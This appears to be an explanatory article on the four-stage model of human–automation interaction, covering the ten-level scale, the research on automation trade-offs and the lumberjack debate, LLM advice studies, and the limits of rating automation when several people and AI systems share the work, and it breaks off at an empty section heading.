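# The four-stage model of automation and how to rate work split among people and AI systems

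## What are the four stages, and how are they rated?

The four-stage model of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a task. It splits the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the decision. An assessor rates each function separately, according to how much of it the machine performs. The model comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and its early applications were mostly in aviation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the model its standard form.

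The four-stage model is meant to help engineers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Automation here means any device or system that does, in whole or in part, something a person used to do or could do. Because this includes partial automation, two automated designs can leave a person with quite different work.

Much of the groundwork for the model appeared in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the report of an expert panel that Wickens chaired. The panel wanted engineers to start from the people in the control room, rather than automate something because the technology for it exists. Automation should make up for controllers' weakness at watching for rare events and projecting several flight paths forward in time, while preserving their skill at solving unfamiliar problems and negotiating with one another.

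### The ten-level scale

Levels of automation are older than the four stages. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for a person to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. No robot could do such work alone, and an operator who steered every movement struggled with murky water, delayed signals and clumsy arms. In intermediate arrangements, the operator gave the computer a short program, such as one to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, then watched the arm carry it out and took back control if something went wrong. The scale that goes back to this work sorts such arrangements into ten levels.

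At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4, which the person may accept or reject. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it chooses and acts alone, regardless of what the person wants.

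Up to level 4, the levels differ in how many options the computer leaves open. From 5 to 7, they differ in how much consent the computer needs before it acts, and above 7, only in how much the person learns afterwards. All the levels describe the choice of an action and what follows from it. None describes how the computer gathered its information or what it inferred from it, so Parasuraman and colleagues treat the scale as mainly about decisions.

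The National Research Council had reached the same view two years earlier. Its panel also warned that the level numbers are qualitative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". Level 8 is therefore not twice as automated as level 4, and the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. The numbers work best as labels for different ways of dividing the work.

A single number also hides differences between systems. For example, two systems might each suggest one route to an air traffic controller, which puts both at level 4. One shows the controller all the traffic it used to work out the route, and the other shows only the aircraft its software selected as relevant. Both controllers have the same formal freedom to refuse the route, but the second has much less information for deciding whether to accept it.

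### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues captured such differences by borrowing a simplified account of how one person does a task. The person senses something, makes sense of it using perception and working memory, decides what to do, and responds. A machine can perform a counterpart to each of these stages, doing anywhere from none to all of the work. NASA training slides describe the level of automation at a given stage as the amount of human mental and physical work that the automation replaces.

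Information acquisition is the sensing and recording of data. At a low level of automation, a machine moves the sensors. Civil air traffic control radars, for example, sweep the sky in a fixed pattern, so nobody has to point them. At a moderate level, the machine also organizes the incoming data. Controllers keep a flight strip for each aircraft, a short record of its identity, route and altitude, and an electronic version can list the strips by priority for handling. At a higher level, the machine selects which items the controller sees.

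That last possibility separates highlighting from filtering. Suppose a system brightens the symbols of two aircraft on converging courses. The controller can still see every other aircraft on the screen, and may notice a second pair that the system missed. A filter removes whatever fails its test, so a pair that it wrongly rejects never reaches the screen. Highlighting preserves access to raw data, meaning information as it first arrives, before any system filters, scores or summarises it. Filtering can cut off that access, and a person who sees only the filtered display has no direct way of finding the filter's mistakes, however alert they are. The National Research Council defined filtering slightly differently, treating greying out the less relevant items as a mild form of it and suppressing them as "total filtering".

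Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. A cockpit predictor display, a low-level form, shows where a neighbouring aircraft will be if it stays on course, so the pilot does not have to extrapolate. Higher-level forms combine several variables into one value. In the panel's example, the system uses the position, heading and speed of two aircraft to compute the time until they would meet, then converts that time into a priority score. The controller gets one number instead of half a dozen, but cannot tell from it alone which measurement most affected the score.

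Decision selection is the choice among possible actions, and the ten-level scale applies to it directly. A predictor display only needs to show where the aircraft will go, but a system that recommends an action also needs assumptions, stated or unstated, about how bad each outcome would be. A ground-proximity warning system recommends a single manoeuvre, in effect "pull up", and the pilot can disregard it, which makes it level 4. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft flies the escape manoeuvre itself, and Parasuraman and colleagues put it at level 7. A version that announced the manoeuvre and gave the pilot a few seconds to cancel it would be level 6.

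Action implementation is carrying out the chosen action, and automating it means a machine does work that a person would otherwise do by hand or voice. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, and a controller hands each aircraft over to a colleague when it crosses into the next sector. At a low level of automation, the controller does this by hand and voice. At a high level, the controller presses one key and the system completes the handoff. In both cases the controller alone decides to hand over the aircraft, so the one-key handoff has high automation at the last stage and little or none at the stage before it.

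The 1998 panel used three scales. It rated acquisition and analysis together by checking a system for six features: filtering, sending different information to different users, transforming data, stating confidence, cross-checking sensors, and answering requests for information. A system with all six had a high level of automation, and one with none had a low level. The panel rated action implementation as either manual or automatic. In the 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues separated acquisition from analysis, making four scales, and let all four vary by degrees.

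### Stage profiles

A system's stage profile is its set of four levels, one for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues draw it as four parallel scales, with a line joining the system's position on each. They compare two imaginary systems, one with fairly high automation of acquisition and little automation of the other stages, and one with high automation of all four. Devices that keep aircraft from hitting the ground are a more concrete pair of examples.

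| Stage | Ground-proximity warning | Automatic ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: instruments measure height and rate of descent | High: instruments take the measurements |
| Information analysis | High: a computer works out whether the aircraft is in danger | High: a computer works out whether the aircraft is in danger |
| Decision selection | Level 4: recommends one manoeuvre | Level 7: selects the manoeuvre and informs the pilot |
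| Action implementation | Low: the pilot flies the manoeuvre | High: the computer flies the manoeuvre |

Only the decision row has numbers, because only that stage has a numbered scale. The other entries are rough judgements based on what the equipment does. Even so, the table shows that the difference between the two devices is in the last two rows, which calling one "more automated" would not show.

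The rows are not fully independent. According to the National Research Council, a designer can freely choose how the last stage works only while the decision level is low. At levels 2 to 4, a controller can act on the computer's advice by speaking a clearance (an instruction or permission to a pilot) or by sending it with one keystroke. At the upper levels, the computer executes its own choice, so there is no manual option.

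A profile may also change while the system is running. The National Research Council recommended that designers consider adaptable automation when they automate decisions heavily. Adaptable automation lets users set the degree of automation to suit their current needs and workload. The system then has a range of profiles, and an assessor has to find out which one was in use when an event occurred.

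### Choosing the levels

The design procedure is a loop in which a designer decides which stages to automate, gives each a provisional level, and asks how that level would affect the person who works with the system. Parasuraman and colleagues use four of these effects as their primary criteria.

Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on attention and memory. A predictor display lowers it, but automation that takes many keystrokes to set up can raise it, sometimes at the busiest moment. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, and it tends to suffer when another person or a machine makes the changes. Complacency is the habit of checking too little because the machine is usually right. It matters most when the machine is very reliable but not perfect, because a long run of correct outputs gives the person little reason to look for the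 rare wrong one.

The fourth is skill loss, which develops slowly. People who stop performing a function become worse at it, and the loss shows only when the automation fails and they have to take over. The National Research Council therefore recommended that designers not let recovery from a failure depend on skills that are likely to fade. Where it must, people need regular practice.

The criteria can conflict. Raising the level of decision automation often reduces workload but may weaken awareness and skill. Experimenters have since tried to measure these trade-offs one stage at a time.

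The secondary criteria, applied after the primary ones, are chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. To assess reliability, engineers can draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it. In the National Research Council's example, the radar function fails if any of four components fails: the antennas, the computers, the displays, or the controller's attention to the displays. If each fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that the whole function fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. Redundancy lowers the risk. With a main and a backup computer, both must fail before the computing function is lost, which happens once in ten thousand times under the same assumptions.

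The panel distrusted the totals that such calculations produce. A reliability of .997 is an average with a wide margin around it. Analysts cannot list every failure in advance, and the panel doubted that any of them would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's radar approach control with a backhoe. Failure rates for people and software are even harder to estimate. The method is better at showing where a human error would matter a great deal and where it would not, even when nobody knows the exact rates.

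The risk of a decision is the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. The panel compared two actions an air traffic controller's computer could take. An automatic handoff to another controller has predictable consequences that are seldom serious. The outcome of an automatic instruction to an aircraft is less certain, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. High decision automation therefore suits handoffs much better than instructions. However, Parasuraman and colleagues accept full automation where a person would have no time to respond. In a nuclear reactor, for example, control rods drop into the core when serious trouble arises, without waiting for an operator.

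The levels this procedure produces are upper bounds. If the criteria permit level 4 for a decision, a designer may still choose level 2, and evidence that the software is less reliable than expected is a reason to lower the level.

### The advice for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues apply the procedure to air traffic control and recommend high automation of information acquisition and analysis, provided the systems prove reliable. For decisions, they recommend high levels only where the risk is low. Otherwise, the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4.

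The National Research Council had set the same ceiling for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. A design could exceed it only if it prevented loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and let people recover from a failure and resolve the conflict if two aircraft came too close together.

When designers heavily automate risky decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues advise leaving part of the last stage, action, to a person. Executing a decision is often the easiest part to automate, but a person who has to carry out the computer's choice has an occasion to look at it and may catch an error before it takes effect. The 1998 panel gave the same reason for having controllers act by hand or voice when the computer proposes a single option.

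It applied the idea to the cockpit as well. Ground controllers can send instructions to an aircraft as digital messages, and those about the control of the aircraft could easily go straight into the flight management system, the computer that guides the flight. The National Research Council opposed this and wanted the pilot to actively choose to load each such message. The panel feared that pilots would otherwise probably lose track of what the messages contained.

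How much protection this human check gives depends on the person. Pressing a key to load a message is deliberate the first time but may be a reflex by the thousandth. The check also depends on the earlier stages. A controller who speaks a clearance aloud can notice that it sends an aircraft towards another one on the screen, but not if a filter has removed the other aircraft. A high level of filtering at the start can therefore weaken a human check at the end, although the two are in different rows of the profile.

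### Limits that the authors state

Parasuraman and colleagues present the model as a simple guide to design and acknowledge where it is rough. The stages overlap in time, and people often act to find something out, so the sequence runs in cycles. The borders between stages can also blur. Listing flight strips by priority counts as acquisition, but the system must first work out the priorities, which is analysis.

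Only the decision stage has a written description for each of its ten levels. The other three stages have only examples of lower and higher forms of automation, so two assessors may agree that a warning system is at level 4 for decisions but have no definition to settle whether its analysis is "moderate" or "high".

Finally, the criteria have no weights. If a design cuts a controller's workload by a third but slows the response to a failure by two seconds, the designer should consider both effects under the model, but it gives no way to weigh one against the other. The air traffic advice avoids this problem by setting a ceiling on automation for risky decisions, which is itself a judgement about what matters most.

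### One operator

The model is also limited by its starting assumption that one person, the human operator, is in charge of the machine. The four stages come from an account of how one person's mind works. The ten levels describe what "the computer" does and what "the human" may do about it. Workload, awareness, complacency and skill are all conditions of an individual.

Air traffic control never fitted this picture exactly, since controllers in neighbouring sectors, pilots and airline dispatchers all help manage the same flight. The National Research Council observed that a controller who loses authority to pilots may face much the same difficulties as one who loses it to a computer. Authority here means the right to decide, change or stop an outcome, whoever does the work. The Council also called for studies of what happens when two or more coordinating agents receive contradictory information.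 Its panel wanted to protect teamwork, among other things, but the four primary criteria of 2000 do not include it.

An agent is a person or an AI system that performs part of a shared piece of work. A pipeline is a series of steps, performed by different agents, that turns incoming information into an action. A step is one agent's part of the pipeline, and it may contain several of the four stages.

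In this example, an air traffic clearance passes through a pipeline of three steps. First, a decision aid on the ground takes in traffic data, predicts a conflict and proposes a new route, which covers acquisition, analysis and a decision at level 4. A controller then reviews the proposal and sends it to the pilot, who reads the message, judges whether the aircraft can comply and loads the route. The controller's and pilot's steps each have their own information, decision and action.

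## Does it matter which stage is automated when one person is in charge?

Most experiments on the stages use the arrangement the model assumes, with one person working with one machine. Researchers give some participants information and others a recommended action, then compare how they do when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Recommendations tend to help more than information does when the machine is right and to do more harm when it is wrong. This pattern is fairly consistent in laboratory tasks, but researchers dispute whether it holds for experienced professionals using complicated equipment, partly because few studies have tested them.

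### Information against recommendations

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues had only one direct comparison to draw on. Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked participants to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, using an aid that sometimes made mistakes. Some participants received only the aircraft's identity (automation of information analysis), others received only a recommendation on whether to engage it (automation of decision selection), and a third group received both. All three groups benefited when the aid was accurate. When it was wrong, performance suffered more among participants who had only the recommendation than among those who had only the identity. A likely reason is that someone who learns only that an aircraft is hostile still has to decide what to do, and may notice in the process that the identification seems wrong.

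Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made this comparison with pilots in simulated icing conditions. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or tailplane, and the resulting stalls need nearly opposite handling, so a pilot who misjudges the ice can make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the ice, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for handling it. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling. Inaccurate information left them worse off than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display, particularly in unfamiliar icing conditions. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

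The status display reduced the damage from an error but did not eliminate it, because a pilot who believes a false report of wing ice will choose the wrong response even if no machine recommends it.

In a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), eighteen participants worked on a simulation of military command and control, matching enemy units with friendly units that could fire on them. An automated aid either set out the relevant information or gave one of three forms of decision support. Its output was correct 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. With the 80 per cent aid, wrong outputs reduced participants' accuracy more under all three forms of decision support than under information support. With the 60 per cent aid, the stage made no difference to the loss of accuracy.

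The 60 per cent result probably arises because people who find an aid wrong two times in five have good reason to check everything, whichever stage it automates. People are more likely to become complacent with the better aid, and the kind of output then matters more. Even so, going from 60 to 80 per cent halves the number of errors, so each remaining error would have to do more than twice as much harm for the worse aid to be preferable.

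Automating the late stages of a task can harm a person's attention even when the machine gives no bad advice. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared three ways for a single pilot to track, monitor and attack targets. The pilot did everything by hand, the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to the pilot, or the computer did both. Tracking was worst when the pilot did everything by hand. However, pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything.

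### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Experiments like these are small, and they automate different things in different ways. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two versions of a task that differed in how much the machine did. To pool the results, Onnasch and colleagues needed a common way to rank versions by how automated they were, which they called the degree of automation.

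One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, automates a later stage at the same level, or does both. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system described earlier therefore has a higher degree than the ground-proximity warning, because the two match on information and the avoidance system does more of the deciding and acting. This definition doesn't rank every pair. For example, one traffic display might filter aircraft heavily but give no advice, while another shows every aircraft and lists some possible routes. The first automates more of acquisition, and the second automates more of the decision. Ranking them would require knowing how levels at one stage compare with levels at another, and Onnasch and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure this. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

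Within each experiment, they ranked the versions once by degree of automation and once by result, treating two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of versions, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. It is +1 if the more automated version in a pair always has the higher result, −1 if it always has the lower, and around 0 if there is no tendency either way.

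Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and the most automated version significantly outperforms the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs then agree with the ranking by degree. With the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about .82. In an experiment with two versions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. The individual values are therefore coarse, and a perfect score may come from a single significant difference of modest size.

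Averaging tau over the experiments that measured each outcome gave these results.

| Outcome as degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | How the experiments split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with working automation | 16 | +.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better |
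| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The gain in routine performance is the firmest finding. The loss after a failure is also statistically significant, though it comes from fewer experiments. The other two results are weaker. In the published table, the fall in workload narrowly missed significance (p = .056) and the fall in situation awareness narrowly reached it (p = .049). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only a difference in the predicted direction.

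One of the clearest cases is an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues on how the stage of automation affected people controlling a simulated robotic arm, both in routine operation and when something went wrong. The basic choice is between a display that shows how far the arm has strayed from its path and an autopilot that moves the arm along it. In the meta-analysis, the experiment has a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness, so the version that made the work easiest also left people least aware of what was happening.

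Onnasch and colleagues counted a failure only when the automation stopped altogether after a period of reliable work, leaving the person to do the task by hand. They treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues provided data on routine performance, but none for the failure or awareness rows of the table. Their findings about wrong advice are therefore separate evidence that the meta-analysis does not include.

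### Where the costs rise

Onnasch and colleagues examined why some experiments showed a strong trade-off and others none. The stage of automation made a clear difference, but the participants' expertise and the number of tasks they did at once did not. Six experiments compared automation that stopped at information analysis with automation that went on to decision selection. In these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure, compared with +.51 and −.34 across all experiments.

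That −.90 is the most striking number in the meta-analysis, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Their taus were −.82 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch co-authored both experiments. The experiments on wrong advice strengthen the case that automation does much more harm when it moves from analysis to decisions, since they found a similar difference with other tasks and participants. Still, −.90 is not a precise estimate of how much worse decision automation is.

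Onnasch and colleagues explain the jump by the generation effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they have produced them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the system's state and can use that knowledge if the automation stops. Operators have less reason to keep track when the automation chooses for them. Decision aids can also go wrong in how they weigh the possible outcomes. A program may have all the facts right, including the diagnosis, but recommend surgery that the doctor considers wrong for the patient, because the program gives less weight to the dangers of an operation than the doctor does.

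Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where they may have to take over by hand. In their data, every increase in the degree of automation seemed to add some risk. They did not find that a medium degree is best, as some earlier work had suggested, so designers have to weigh better routine performance against greater difficulty when the automation fails.

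### The lumberjack claim

The more of a task a machine does, the better the work goes while the machine works properly, and the worse the person copes when it fails. Wickens and his co-workers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately and find the job less demanding. But if that version makes an error, their performance should fall further than it would with a less automated one. The claim is about averages, so one surgeon who copes well with a failure does not refute it.

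In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens attributed people's poor handling of such failures partly to complacency and skill loss. People may also notice a problem without understanding it, because they did not make the decisions that led to it and the machine does not show what it is doing or why. His example of complacency is a 1985 China Airlines flight whose crew did not monitor engine thrust. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the Boeing 747 rolled over and fell thousands of metres before the pilots regained control.

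### Licensed operators in control-room simulators

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used students. Only three tested experts, in realistic simulations of jobs such as flying and air traffic control. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, thought this was too little evidence to support predictions about complex workplaces. They had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce from results on simple tasks how a control-room crew will behave. They preferred to develop principles by observing complex work itself.

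Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined four simulator studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when the operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

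A reanalysis of a 1998 study raised a different problem, which was how to determine the level of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six scenarios by how much automation each involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from records of how often and for how long automatic controllers, protections and programmed sequences had been active, and how much operators had done by hand. Depending on how they combined these records, almost any classification of a scenario was possible. Ranking levels of automation is much harder in a working plant, where dozens of automatic devices switch on and off as conditions change, than in an experiment where the researcher has built three versions of an aid and knows which one does the most.

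The most direct test of the lumberjack claim was an experiment on computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had eight licensed crews each carry out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A valve failed to close during the work. Contrary to the lumberjack claim, situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews handled the failure. They advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex ones.

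However, according to the 2018 presentation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more difficulty staying in the loop as the degree of automation increased. These effects were statistically stronger than the increase in situation awareness, which was borderline (p = .05).

### The reply

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the claim. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation fails, but in this experiment the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault could reasonably be expected to help operators handle it. A proper test would have the procedure system stop, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report that the valve was stuck.

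Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' ratings of how important various plant measurements were. Someone can know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed, which is what helps in an emergency. Eight crews might also be too few to detect a real difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gain in normal work with the loss in a failure. Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight, since they dealt most directly with the question.

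In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they reviewed three aviation incidents and argued that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly. In one of them, the loss of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to reduce engine power during the approach, as its designers had programmed it to do. This is hard to describe as anything but a failure of automation, yet it does not resemble an aid that simply switches off.

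They are right that real failures are more varied than those in most experiments. However, the broader definition is only a partial defense of the nuclear experiment. In the Amsterdam accident, a bad measurement caused the automation to take a harmful action, whereas the stuck valve did not cause the procedure system to mislead anyone. It is useful to know that automating procedures did not make crews detectably worse at dealing with a fault in the plant, but the experiment did not test whether they would have managed as well with a procedure system that was itself wrong.

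### What the professional evidence amounts to

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 comparison of studies with professionals shows little sign of a trade-off. It includes two studies of military personnel controlling simulated drones, one of air traffic controllers, the icing experiment with pilots, and their own two experiments on procedures. Most of its entries are zeros, meaning no relation between degree of automation and the outcome.

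Many of those zeros are weak evidence of no effect. One of the drone studies had six participants and the other had three for each degree of automation, so only a very large effect could have reached significance. In the air traffic control study, twenty controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .14). In the first procedure experiment, automation made routine work more efficient without affecting anything else the researchers measured. But most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they could ignore the procedure system.

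Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison gives Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment a score for routine performance but leaves its failure column empty, following the meta-analysis, which did not code wrong advice as a failure. Yet the experiment's main result concerned wrong advice. Working pilots in a realistic simulator suffered more from bad recommendations than from bad information, and no other study in the comparison comes as close to a direct test of this in professionals.

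Evidence from other complex jobs is more favourable to automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested different levels of automation in a rail signalling simulator. Workload fell as the level rose, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. They also thought that a middle level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost. Here too, the disruption was to the railway, and the automation kept working.

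The two sides are therefore closer than their papers suggest. High automation seems to help professionals deal with faults in the equipment they control, as long as the automation itself works correctly. When the automation gives wrong advice, the best available experiment with professionals matches the laboratory findings. Little is known about what professionals do when a highly automated aid stops completely, the case the lumberjack claim describes most directly. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the claim applies to complex real work.

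### AI systems as the aid

Large language models have revived this comparison, since the same system can find documents, summarise them or give an answer. Si and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and others read an explanation from ChatGPT that argued for a verdict. Participants with the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. This resembles Crocoll and Coury's result, although the advice here was a convincing paragraph rather than a recommendation on a screen.

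In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) always gave their 308 participants an answer but varied the material shown alongside it. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Offering sources restores some access to raw data without lowering the level of decision automation.

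In an experiment on investment decisions, Reicherts and colleagues (2025) compared an AI system that recommended investments with one that commented on participants' own reasoning. The comments led to slightly better decisions and fitted more easily into how people were already thinking. The recommendations took less effort to use and gave participants more ideas that were new to them. Older researchers described the same trade-off between workload and involvement, but here the system that required more effort also led to slightly better decisions, even without a breakdown.

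These studies match the older pattern on wrong advice, but their tasks correspond only loosely to the stages. When the task is to answer a question, the answer is both the analysis and the decision, so an experimenter cannot automate one without the other. A doctor or benefits officer still has a separate decision to make after reading a summary, and an error or omission in the summary can affect that decision even if the system recommends nothing. Most participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and none of the experiments measured how well people worked by hand after the AI system was taken away.

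## Why does the rating break down when several people and AI systems share the work?

In the experiments in the last section, one person sits in front of one machine, so it is clear whose work the machine takes over. When a caseworker, a manager and three systems all affect the same claim, an assessor must first choose what to rate. Depending on that choice, the assessor can conclude that a person decides the claim or that hardly anyone does.

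### One office, three ratings

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims and pays each one unless somebody stops it. A records system gathers each claimant's details from other agencies' databases. A scoring system then estimates how likely each claim is to be wrong and flags the 100 that score above a threshold. A caseworker sees only those 100, each with a short summary from the scoring system. She stops 90 and lets 10 through. A payment system halts payment on the 90 and pays the other 910. A manager set the threshold a year earlier and has not looked at a claim since.

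One way to rate the office is by its decision step. A flag amounts to a suggestion to stop the claim, which the caseworker may accept or reject. That is level 4 on the ten-level scale, where a person makes the decision.

Another way is to count claims. The office settled 900 of the 1,000 with no person involved. If staff can look up a paid claim but are not notified of it, the scoring system is working at level 8 for those 900.

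An assessor could also count only refusals. There were 90, and the caseworker signed every one.

| Unit | What the assessor looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision step | Who chooses once a claim reaches the caseworker | A person, with advice at level 4 |
| Claim | Claims that no person looked at | 900 of 1,000 |
| Refusal | Refusals that a person signed | 90 of 90 |

Each rating is correct for its unit and useful to somebody. A claimant who has lost a payment will want to know whether a person considered the case, which the count of refusals shows. An auditor looking for overpayments needs the count of claims. If 20 of the 900 unflagged claims were false, the caseworker could not have caught them however carefully she worked. A trainer who wants to improve the caseworker's judgement needs to know what happens at the decision step. Any of the three ratings becomes misleading when someone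 presents it as the level of automation of the whole office.

The 900 unflagged claims count as automated work. Before the office bought the scoring system, a caseworker who read a claim and found nothing wrong with it was deciding to pay it. The scoring system now does that work.

### Each agent has four stages of its own

The scoring system, the caseworker and the payment system each carry out all four stages, and each one's action provides information for the next. The scoring system takes in the records, computes a score, selects "flag" or "do not flag", and sends the claim to the caseworker or to payment. The caseworker reads the summary, weighs it, decides, and enters "stop" or "pay". The payment system reads her entry, matches it to an account, selects the payment to hold, and holds it.

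The stage a piece of work belongs to therefore depends on whose work the assessor is considering. For the caseworker, flagging is a severe form of information acquisition, because the filter removes 900 claims before she sees anything. For the claimants, it is decision selection, because a claim without a flag gets paid. A stage profile has one row for each function and cannot show that the same operation belongs in two rows.

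The same thing happens when AI systems divide a job among themselves. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) describes how a planning agent's output can become the structure of another agent's task, and a reviewing agent's critique can become the criterion for a decision. Details drop out at each handoff, and agents may treat a compressed summary as authoritative. A lawyer or engineer who receives the final output inherits the decisions the agents have already made. In the benefits office, a summary might mention that a claimant's income doubled in March but omit that she corrected the figure in April. The caseworker could then reason correctly and still refuse a valid claim.

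Liu's evidence comes from simulations, one of them with 8,000 tasks and seven ways of organising the agents, and from recorded runs of real language models. The efficiency measure in these studies already includes a penalty for handoffs, so the studies are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often it does damage in real offices.

### Where the boundary falls

An assessor also has to choose which agents count as part of the system, and this choice can change the rating even though the software stays the same. If the system is only the caseworker and her screen, a person decides with a computer's advice. If it also includes every claim the scoring system handles, no person sees most claims. If it includes the agencies that supply the records, the clerk who typed a claimant's income into a tax database does part of the information acquisition. If it includes an appeals panel,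 people make the final decision on any refusal that a claimant contests.

The four-stage model has no rule for drawing this boundary. It starts from one operator and one machine, where the boundary seems obvious, and later work on levels of automation mostly did the same. According to *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, splitting a task into subtasks and sharing them between a person and a machine keeps the focus on "a single human-automation unit".

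A boundary can leave out a lot of automation, as it does in driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale that the US road safety regulator has adopted. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the car's motion. A car with only automatic emergency braking therefore counts as having no automation.

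Whoever draws the boundary may also have an interest in the rating. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes a clause of the SAE standard under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. The vendor of the scoring system could likewise call it a decision aid, which would fairly describe its role in the 100 claims that reach the caseworker but not in the rest.

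### Decisions that come before the claims

By setting the threshold, the manager decided in advance, for every score the system might produce, whether a person would look at the claim. This was a human decision, perhaps the most important one in the office, so an assessor could add a fourth rating in which a person decided all 1,000 claims.

However, the manager chose the rule without seeing any of the claims it would apply to. If a new kind of employment contract has since become common, and honest claimants who have one tend to score high, the rule now covers a situation the manager never considered. Developers also chose in advance the past cases from which the scoring system learned what a false claim looks like, and someone decided that unflagged claims should go straight to payment rather than wait for a check.

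Engineers also set thresholds for aircraft equipment, deciding in advance how dangerous an approach to the ground must be before a warning sounds. If no warning sounds, the pilot is still flying the aircraft and may see a hill ahead. When the scoring system does not flag a claim, nobody is in the pilot's position, so its threshold determines whether a claim has an operator at all, not just when the operator gets advice.

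A stage profile describes a system while it is working, so it has no row for these earlier decisions. David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop one of the best-known sets of levels, reports a related objection in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). The researcher Naikar had argued that levels ignore how a system changes over time, and record who does what rather than who can do what. The manager can affect every claim by changing the threshold on any day, but a record of who handled each claim would not show this.

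### Branches and loops

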